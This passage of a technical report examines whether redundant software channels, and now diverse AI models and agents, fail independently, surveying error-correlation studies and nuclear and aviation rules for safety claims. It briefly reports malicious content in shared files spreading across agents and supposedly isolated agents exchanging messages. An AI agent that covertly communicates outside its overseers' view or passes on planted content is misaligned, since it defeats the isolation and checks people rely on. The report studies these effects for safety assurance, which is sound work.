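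If both channels are too complex to be perfect, assessors sometimes choose cautious pfds for each and multiply them, hoping the caution makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) formalize this reasoning in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. The assessor states a probability that the pair is "not worse than independence", meaning the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would.

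A simple case shows how such a belief affects the result. Suppose the assessor knows both pfds and gives probability $\phi$ to the pair being no worse than independent. If that belief is wrong, the joint pfd could be as high as the smaller of the two pfds. On average it is therefore at most

$$\phi \times \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + (1-\phi) \times \min(\text{pfd}_A, \text{pfd}_B).$$

Testing the pair together then helps, because a high joint pfd would probably have caused a failure during the tests. The next table applies this reasoning to two channels that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The last column assumes the least favourable joint pfd after 46,000 joint tests without a failure.

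| Belief that the pair is no worse than independent | Average joint pfd before testing | Average joint pfd after 46,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 165,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 99% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 11 million |

An assessor who starts with a 99% belief could reach Sizewell B's target after five months of testing instead of 438 years. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, because the table gives averages, while 438 years of testing would give 99% confidence. But the result depends mostly on the initial belief. An assessor who starts at 50% ends with a figure more than sixty times worse from the same tests.

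It may be reasonable to believe strongly that a particular pair of programs will fail together less often than independence predicts, because most pairs can do so even when the average pair does worse. But that belief requires evidence that this is true of programs from the plant's developers. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair failed together about 35 times as often as independence predicts, so using separate teams would not by itself justify 99% confidence.

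Even a simple hardware backup may need a cautious calculation, since its failures might depend on the demand. In *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derive one for a pair of channels, one hardware-only and one software-based, without assuming that the two fail independently.

### What analysts put into plant risk models

The contractors who studied plant risk models for ONR found that analysts usually assume a software fault disables every redundant channel that uses the software. Some workshop participants questioned whether this is realistic, because single channels in redundant systems have failed while the others kept working. The contractors still consider this assumption the simplest in most cases, as long as the fault's probability is a best estimate.

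The other difficulty is making best estimates. The 46,000 tests that support 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence also support about 1 in 66,000 at 50% confidence. Most software has not had that much statistical testing, and the contractors found no accepted way to turn other evidence into a best estimate. Inspectors sympathised with the wish for realistic figures but feared that they would lead to weaker claims in the main safety case.

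The Hinkley Point C model is among the most detailed in Britain. It breaks control systems down into parts such as sensors, processors and shared platforms, and gives each part its own probability of failure. This makes it easier to see how much a shared part contributes to the risk. But the added detail doesn't make up for missing data. For one control system, the model uses software failure probabilities lower than analysts would normally allow for a system of its class.

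Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have gone further in trying to calculate the probabilities. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) describe two methods, BAHAMAS for software with little test data and ORCAS for software with plenty. BAHAMAS estimates how likely developers are to make mistakes and reviewers to miss them. A modified beta factor then gives the share of software failures that affects several components. ORCAS draws on reliability growth models, which Butler and Finelli had found unable to support very low failure rates.

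Bao and colleagues applied the framework to examples that included a reactor trip system, but describe the results as demonstrations based on very limited design information and test data rather than assessments of real systems. Validating the estimates would require comparing predicted joint failures with the failures of many real systems. Even if the predictions were accurate for unreliable software, they might not be for reliable software, as Butler and Finelli warned about reliability models in general. The contractors who reviewed the wider field for ONR found no method whose data a significant part of the technical community would accept.

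The models are more useful for finding out how much the software figure affects the plant's risk. The contractors suggest that the operator may be able to relax the software requirements if the risk stays acceptable even with a very poor figure. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the operator knows which pair of channels needs better evidence or a simpler backup.

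## Do different AI models fail on the same tasks?

Giving one job to two AI models is much cheaper than hiring two teams of programmers. The models are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write programs. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, to pursue a task over several steps. Unlike nuclear protection systems, these systems fail often enough for researchers to count joint failures. Most studies find many more joint failures than would occur if the models failed independently, but the excess depends heavily on the models and the task.

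### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. Questions that either model answered correctly are left out, so two models can't get a high agreement score just by being accurate.

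When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often.

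In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

This measure shows how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both fail. They still fail together on only 1% of questions. Matching answers matter most when a system relies on disagreement to reveal mistakes. The reliability of a one-out-of-two system depends on how often both channels fail, whether or not they fail in the same way.

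### Separating shared errors from high accuracy

A measure called error consistency comes closer to what an assessor needs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain it before introducing their own version. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Accurate models score highly on this even if they fail independently, because both are usually right. For models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the share expected by chance is

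$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$k$ is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, $k$ is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The models then differ on 9% of questions, so each is wrong alone on 4.5% and both are wrong on 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

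For two models with the same error rate $p$, the probability that both fail is

$$p^2 + k\,p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $kp$, so $k$ works much like a beta factor. Nobody has shown that either stays constant as failures become rarer.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which uses the probability each model gives to every option. CAPA calculates observed agreement as the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It calculates the agreement expected by chance as if each model spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. It then combines the two values using the same formula as error consistency.

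That assumption can mislead, because one wrong option is often much more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore estimated chance agreement separately for each question. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Even after this correction, most groups of pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

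The correction helps identify unusually similar pairs of models, but it removes the mistakes that nearly all models make. A safety assessor would want to count those mistakes.

### How many independent opinions a panel provides

Developers often have several models judge a piece of work and take a majority vote. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people.

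The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. In a simulation, a panel of nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\varphi$, their effective number of independent votes is

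$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}.$$

Kohli measured a correlation of $\varphi = 0.39$, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above $1/\varphi$, or about 2.6.

Other studies find different correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models chose the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. The formula gives the last two figures in the right-hand column.

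| Task | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing the better answer | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Rough estimates | 15 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |

Some of this correlation exists because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, but he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty would be the share of AI models that fail on a question, and most AI models may fail on a question that people find easy.

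The rough estimates fit Eckhardt and Lee's model well. When one AI model estimated the answer to the same question repeatedly in the same run, its estimates varied almost independently around their average. But that average was inaccurate, and two different AI models tended to be inaccurate on the same questions.

Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. One correct channel is enough for a reactor trip system, but legal questions have no safe default like shutting down, and a user who sees 15 answers can't tell which is right.

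### Programs written by several models

Language models have also made it easy to repeat the kind of experiment Knight and Leveson ran. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest on a larger set of tests.

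On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if they failed independently. On inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size, the average was 72%.

The researchers then simulated majority voting. On average, a single program passed every test 88% of the time, a vote among three programs 90% and a vote among five 91%. They compared this gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

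| Versions in the vote | Share of the possible gain with three versions | Share with five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall properties of a grid, such as its size, instead of how its values were arranged.

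Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents and found that programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same inputs. They asked for 69 programs, using five agent systems, 23 models and three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Of those, 27 never failed in a million random cases. Among the 21 that did fail, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%).

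One geometric mistake caused most of these matches. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Using CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, they also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend.

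Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs. Weaker models shared simple errors that the strongest ones avoided. One common fault was using a method too slow for large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models and none came from the strongest.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests common sense with misleading cues, the pairs with the most similar failures were also weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. This comparison is harder to interpret because it measures overlap as a share of all the questions either model failed, and that share falls automatically when one model fails much less often than the other.

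The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, strong models probably fail mostly where one wrong option is very plausible or where the answer key is wrong. If the key were wrong for 1 question in 100, two perfect models would give the same answers to those questions and both be marked wrong. A program can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question can.

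The studies also cover different models. Kim and Goel used models available by early 2025, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest and most expensive ones. These results don't show that two stronger models always fail together more often, but it isn't safe to assume that they will do so less often.

### When agents pass on their mistakes

Agents can also fail together because one of them receives another's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an experiment with 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second, and fixed rules decided whether each agent had succeeded. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. When the models came from different vendors, the figure was still 79%. If the agents had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have been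 about 23%.

Using a different model reduced the dependence, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reliably change it further. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, and the second agent always used a fairly small Mistral model, so other models may behave differently.

A shared weakness is only part of the explanation. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used a stronger model, Grok 4.5, for the first agent, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37% to 6%, although its model had not changed. Grok failed on 33 missions, and the second agent failed on all of those and 80 others, so both failed on only 29% of the missions where either failed. At 29%, the agents look much more independent than at 79%, even though Grok never failed alone.

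Agents that work separately can still fail on the same tasks. *DeployBench* (2026) tested agents using five different models on installing and running research software. In total, 181 attempts failed. All five models failed on 19 tasks, and only some failed on another 31. If each model tried each task once and the failures were independent, all five would have failed together on no more than about ten tasks.

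Agents that communicate can lose their independence even if their models, instructions and tools differ. An agent that reads another's conclusion may stop looking for its own, and a false statement in a shared file can mislead every agent that opens it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted messages between agents. Teams that passed information along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks. Teams without a hierarchy completed 53%, because the correct information could reach agents by another route. In a separate experiment, malicious content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of the agents.

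Developers may not know that their agents are in contact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

### What two agents can share

Two agents can share many causes of failure without communicating. In this table, "plausible" means that no experiment described here varied the cause separately.

| Shared cause | How both agents could fail | Evidence |
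|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both have the same weak spots | Tested, with a clear effect |
| Distillation | A model trained on another's answers learns its mistakes | Plausible |
| Training data | Both models learned the same false claim | Plausible |
| Instructions | Both follow the same misleading wording | Tested, with mixed results |
| Tools | A faulty calculator gives both the same wrong number | Plausible |
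| Retrieved documents | Both rely on the same outdated manual | Plausible |
| Store of lessons or skills | One agent saves a bad lesson and the other uses it | Plausible |
| Evaluator used in training | It rewards both for the same bad habit | Plausible |
| Task specification | It leaves out a dangerous condition | Observed in several studies |

The best evidence concerns the effect of sharing a base model. Copies of one model failed together more than different models did, both when writing programs and when handing over work. The effects of training data and distillation are harder to isolate because companies rarely publish enough detail. Goel and colleagues avoided comparing models from the same developer, partly because one might have been distilled from the other. They still found shared errors, which is consistent with common training data but could have other explanations.

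Rewriting the instructions does little to make two agents independent, but giving both the same poor instructions can create an extra reason for them to fail. Different styles of prompt barely improved voting in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, and varying the prompt did not remove shared errors from the panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, sharing a prompt version made one model's estimates go wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a shared set of worked examples in the prompt, or a shared random seed, could link a model's results on different questions.

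Developers often train one model using another's judgements, which could lead different models to fail on the same tasks. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67%. Two agents trained with that judge might both learn to make mistakes it fails to detect. The study didn't test whether agents trained with such a judge later fail together.

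Mistakes in the specification are better documented. Ron and colleagues found ambiguities, including one in the description of angles. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines 114 programming tasks that models consistently failed. Some were so ambiguous that failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in the model.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) presents a reliability model that includes shared prompts, evidence and training data as possible common causes of failure. It assumes a value for their effect, as analysts often do with a beta factor, instead of measuring it. The model also includes the component that combines the agents' answers, and adding more agents doesn't help if that component fails.

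### When mixing models did help

Mixing models can still reduce failures. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three using majority voting failed an average of 131 times. About 68% of the groups never failed. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the programs would have failed an average of about 173 times.

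The best combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study was GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Voting among three programs from these two models achieved 59% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 69%. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which passed every test on 98% of attempts by itself and 97% when paired with GPT-4.1-mini.

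Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify good combinations of models in advance. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program can store their combined text in less space. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the most different patterns shared about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict how much excess error a pair shared. The method might help a designer choose which models to test together, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

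The most striking evidence for independence comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). For most of the models it compares, deviations across 62 tasks were closely correlated, at 0.90 on average. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, although with so few tasks the true value could be as high as 0.36. Allowing for the difficulty of each question lowered the estimate to 0.09.

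The forecasting study also tested Claude and Gemini, and their errors had a correlation of 0.74. The versions may have differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to describe two models as independent in general, since their errors may be correlated on one kind of task but not on another.

### From exam questions to agents

Agents that write programs, hand over work or install software have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The question-answering results therefore seem to predict the direction of the effect for agents, but they don't predict its size. A correlation of 0.39 from a panel of judges is not a valid estimate for two agents that control equipment.

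An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Tieman and Markou deliberately left out tools and other agent software, but they argue that a comparison of agents should include each agent's instructions, memory, tools and history. These could reduce joint failures, for example if one agent runs a test that catches its model's mistake. They could also cause more joint failures if both agents rely on the same faulty test.

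Agents also work over many steps. Two agents might make different mistakes at the start and both miss the deadline, or make the same early mistake and recover from it in different ways. A measure based on final answers can't distinguish these cases, so developers would also need records of each agent's steps.

The biggest difference is how rare the failures have to be. Most of these models got between a few per cent and a third of their tasks wrong, while a safety system may need to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If agents become that reliable, their failures may be even less independent, as happened with van der Meulen and Revilla's human-written programs, but a few thousand exam questions would produce too few failures to test this.

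## How would the existing rules treat two diverse AI agents?

An operator who wants credit for using two diverse AI agents must base the case on rules that regulators wrote mainly for ordinary software. Some official bodies have said how far those rules apply to AI, and a few are writing new ones.

### What official bodies say about redundant AI

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says its 2026 positions "remain applicable" to machine learning, among other technologies. Its common position has no chapter on AI, so two AI channels in a nuclear safety system would face the same diversity rules as two ordinary programs.

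In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission say they think diversity and redundancy are likely to remain applicable to AI. The paper sets neither requirements nor guidance. The regulators know of no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so confidence may have to come from the rest of the system. They suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology, or using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. They do not quantify what a second AI component would add.

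EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, is more specific. In its concept paper on machine learning, it warns that duplicating a function may not bring the expected improvement, and it recommends checking that the components' errors are uncorrelated. Under the usual aviation rules, different functions or separate development count as grounds for independence. EASA goes further here and comes close to asking that the failures be independent.

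This second issue of the paper dates from March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It covers AI that assists or works with people, but only if the model stays frozen after approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, a trial-and-reward training method that developers commonly use for agents. EASA has since released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

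EASA has also started to write rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives 10 November 2025 as the date of the first proposal, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage process. The short summary EASA published with the proposal does not mention redundancy or diversity.

For industrial systems, ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, includes redundancy, ensembles of models and diversity among its ways of controlling AI failures. Standards Australia's contents list for the report also shows a clause on using a supervision function to keep a system within safe limits. The report informs engineers but sets no requirements, so following it would not by itself earn a higher rating.

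Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, will set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, also lists architectures in its description of the document, but does not mention redundancy or diversity there.

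### One agent proposes and the other checks

Suppose an industrial plant uses two agents from different developers. The first proposes changes to the control system, such as a new pressure limit for an automatic shutdown. The second checks each proposal, and the plant installs the changes that pass. Both agents read the same plant documents and use the same simulator.

Suppose the first agent makes a dangerous proposal 1 time in 100 and the second misses 1 dangerous proposal in 100. The operator can multiply these rates to conclude that a dangerous change gets through 1 time in 10,000 only if the second agent's miss rate was measured on the first agent's real mistakes. If engineers plant their own errors to measure it, they may choose errors that are easier to catch.

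The first agent would get 100 out of 10,000 proposals wrong. If 40 of those mistakes come from an outdated manual that both agents trust, the second agent would approve all 40 and miss perhaps one of the other 60. About 41 dangerous changes would get through, or 1 in 250, which is about 40 times the rate the operator calculated.

The arrangement has one advantage over a panel of models that answers questions. If the second agent rejects a proposal, the plant can usually keep its existing settings. Keeping them is safe unless the plant urgently needs the change. However, an agent that rejects too many good proposals would soon be useless.

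The three nuclear regulators sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Where a failure could be serious but people have time to verify the output, the regulators expect a robust verification process. Where people do not have time, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must contain its failures. If the plant replaces a human reviewer with the second agent, its use of AI moves towards the second category.

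No regulator has ruled on this example. The results below are inferences from the wording of each rule, assuming that the rule's regulator oversees the plant. An inspector might read the rules differently.

### What a British inspector would accept

The reliability claimed for these agents would probably fall well short of the British limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. The claim for each agent would start at about three failures in ten demands, and the operator would need evidence of production excellence and an independent check of the finished software to improve on that.

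Production excellence and independent checks are both difficult to demonstrate for a model that learned its behaviour from data. Production excellence includes testing every function, but nobody has a complete list of a general-purpose agent's functions. An independent team could analyse the code that runs the model, but the agent's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, which ordinary static analysis does not explain. The developer might also refuse to share those numbers.

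Even if an inspector let the operator multiply the two starting figures, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 failures in 100. The inspector would have good reason to refuse, because neither agent would satisfy both parts of the justification by itself.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also considers a diverse channel unacceptable if the operator can't show that the channel meets its specification or that it is independent enough of the other channels. A channel is also unacceptable if it can't always take over properly when another fails. The second agent can block a bad proposal, but the plant would need other arrangements if it depended on getting a good proposal.

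Testing could provide better evidence for agents than for many protection systems, because an agent's tasks may take only minutes and several copies can run at once. If an agent made about 460 realistic proposals without a mistake, that would support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 with 99% confidence. The task force says such tests must reflect real operating conditions, be independent of each other and reveal every failure. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because an engineer has to judge whether each proposal is safe for the plant.

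The evidence also applies to only one version of the agent. For sensors that contain software, the task force requires the operator to check that the installed version is the one the assessors examined. An agent that its developer updates remotely would fail that check. A good record on other tasks would not help much either, because the task force gives credit for operating experience only if the functions and the pattern of inputs are the same, so thousands of hours spent writing websites would not count as evidence for work on pressure limits.

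### The NRC's five criteria

Applying the NRC's criteria for diversity within a digital system would reveal what the two agents share, even though the NRC does not ask for a failure probability.

| What each diverse part must do | The two agents | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perform every safety function by itself | Only the second can block a dangerous change | Have both write the change separately, and install it only if they agree |
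| Avoid common components and shared weaknesses | They read the same documents, and their models may share weaknesses | Use separate documents and test the pair for joint failures |
| Avoid shared resources and tools that could disable both | They use the same simulator | Use separate simulators and computers |
| Be reliable and available when needed | Their reliability is uncertain, and they may need an internet connection | Run them on site and test them on realistic tasks |
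| Pass periodic checks | Engineers can submit proposals with known mistakes | None needed |

Separate documents would help less than separate simulators. The plant has only one set of pipes and valves, so two manuals may both repeat a mistake from the original drawings. The NRC lists identical requirements as a possible cause of redundant systems failing together. Another is unintended interactions, especially between connected systems, which could happen if one agent reads the other's reasoning before reaching its own conclusion.

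If the pair fails any of the criteria, the reviewer would assume that both agents fail together and ask whether the plant would remain safe. Suppose the agents mistakenly raise the shutdown limit from 100 bar to 150 bar. The mistake may be tolerable if a mechanical relief valve opens at 120 bar and the operator can show that it protects the vessel.

This argument depends on what the agents are allowed to change. If they can also switch off the alarm that alerts people when the valve has opened, or schedule the valve for removal, a single misunderstanding could defeat both the shutdown and its backup. The operator would therefore need to ensure that the agents cannot change the backup.

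### Aviation levels for a pair of agents

Suppose the agents adjust an aircraft system. Certifiers normally let two independent programs trade development assurance levels, but at first EASA will not accept AI components that include level A or B software, because it has little experience with such components and lacks methods for meeting some of the most demanding objectives. The next table shows which pairs of levels remain if both programs are agents.

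| Worst outcome | Pairs the usual rules allow | Pairs left for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A with C or better, or B with B | None |
| Hazardous | B with D or better, or C with C | C with C |
| Major | C with whatever the other's own effects require, or D with D | The same, without levels A or B |

The pairs in the last column still need to be independent, and the shared simulator would be a problem. EASA also doesn't allow lowering the level of any item inside an AI component, which it calls a constituent. Two separate constituents may have different levels, but the wording is unclear on whether both could have lower levels because each backs up the other, so an applicant would have to ask EASA.

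EASA also expects applicants to measure how often an AI model makes errors, whereas DO-178C gives no accepted way to assign a failure rate to ordinary software. If the safety assessment requires numbers, the applicant should use these measurements to make a cautious estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. The applicant starts with the error rate on the data used for development and adds a margin for how much worse the model may perform on new data. EASA notes that these error rates are averages, and that relating them to the probabilities in a safety analysis needs more research.

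Measured error rates make it possible to check for correlation, and even a weak correlation matters. Suppose two agents do the same job and each fails on 1 task in 100. If their errors are uncorrelated, they fail together on 1 task in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, the joint failure probability is

$$0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times worse. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 on a panel of nine models. A test on 10,000 tasks would probably reveal the difference here, since the testers would expect about 11 joint failures instead of 1. It would reveal much less about agents that fail on only 1 task in 10,000.

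If the agents only help engineers design the system, they are development tools, and these levels may not apply directly. Waller lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

### One level up from what?

The one-level rule in IEC 61508 fits this pair fairly well, because a dangerous change gets through only if one agent proposes it and the other fails to catch it. If both agents had a systematic capability of SC 1 and were sufficiently independent, the pair could reach SC 2.

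Each agent would have difficulty reaching SC 1, because the techniques developers normally follow to earn that rating offer little guidance on choosing training data or deciding when a model has learned enough. The rule raises an existing rating by one level, so it does not turn two unrated agents into an SC 1 pair.

TR 5469 includes an annex on how IEC 61508 applies to AI, and TS 22440 may eventually give developers a clearer way to get a rating. Even then, the shared simulator would weaken the claim that the two agents are independent.

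### Do rules for protection software suit agents?

A developer could reasonably object that these rules suit small, fixed programs that always give the same output for the same input. Agents can answer the same question differently each time, and they handle tasks that nobody could specify completely. It is also easier to run large numbers of tests on agents, so measurements could replace some of the conventions. Refusing credit for a second agent might leave the plant relying on a tired human reviewer, who could do a worse job.

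The three regulators accept that existing standards were not written for AI, and they warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works. They also think the risk of AI failure may be tolerable where the benefit clearly outweighs it, as when a robot handles radioactive material to reduce people's radiation dose. Rules about programming languages, source code and exhaustive testing do not transfer well to a learned model. The British figure of 1 in 10,000 and the one-level step are conventions for other kinds of system, so there is no strong reason to use them for agents.

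The mathematics of joint failure does not depend on programs behaving the same way every time. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the first agent makes a dangerous proposal on task $x$, and $b(x)$ the chance that the second would approve it. If the random variation in one agent is unrelated to that in the other, the probability that both fail is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,b(x) = E[a]\,E[b] + \text{Cov}(a,b).$$

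This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's result for separately developed programs. Suppose each agent fails half the time on the same 2% of tasks and never on others. Each fails on 1 task in 100 overall, but they fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of tasks, or 1 in 200. If their failures were independent across all tasks, they would fail together on 1 in 10,000. Randomness gives the second agent some chance of catching the first's mistake, but it does not make the hard tasks easier.

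The requirements to look for shared causes and to provide evidence about each agent therefore still apply despite the objection, even if tests have to replace some of the evidence about how each agent's developer built it. The NRC's method of assuming that both agents fail and checking whether the plant can cope also still applies, because it does not depend on how the software works. This method fits the advice in a report on AI that ONR has published, which is to consider the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

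The preference for a simple backup also still applies, and is probably the most useful part of the rules for a designer. A conventional device could reject any shutdown limit above 120 bar, even if the agents agreed on it. Assessors already know how to judge such a device, and the operator could take credit for it without proving that the agents fail independently.

But a fixed limit cannot catch every harmful change. A pressure that is safe at full power may be dangerous during start-up, so the right limit may depend on what the plant is doing. The three regulators also give an example in which no single setting is obviously unsafe. An AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip places another demand on the reactor's protection system. A second agent that checked only whether each maintenance change was reasonable might approve them all.

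## What would an honest independence claim for AI agents say?

An honest claim would give an upper limit on how often two AI agents both fail on the same task, rather than call them independent. The operator would also have to state which tasks and versions the limit covers, who checked it, and what protects people when both agents are wrong.

Suppose the industrial plant now has each of its two agents write every control-system change separately, and a simple comparison program lets a change through only if the two versions match. The operator wants to tell the regulator how much safer this is than relying on one agent.

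### Forty joint failures in 5,000 tasks

The operator gives both agents the same 5,000 tasks, and each agent fails on 100 of them, or 2%. If they failed independently, they would both fail on about 2 tasks (2% of 2% of 5,000), but in the test they both fail on 40.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 4,840 | 60 | 4,900 |
| A fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |

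The joint failure rate is 40 in 5,000, or 0.8%. Since one agent alone fails on 2%, the second agent improves reliability 2.5 times. Multiplying the two failure rates would have predicted an improvement of 50 times. The difference arises because B fails on 40% of the tasks that A fails on, not on 2% of them. The correlation between their failures is

$$\frac{0.008 - 0.02^2}{0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.39,$$

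which happens to match the average in Kohli's panel.

Another 5,000 tasks would probably produce a slightly different count. To allow for this, the operator can look for the joint failure rate $u$ at which a count of 40 or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

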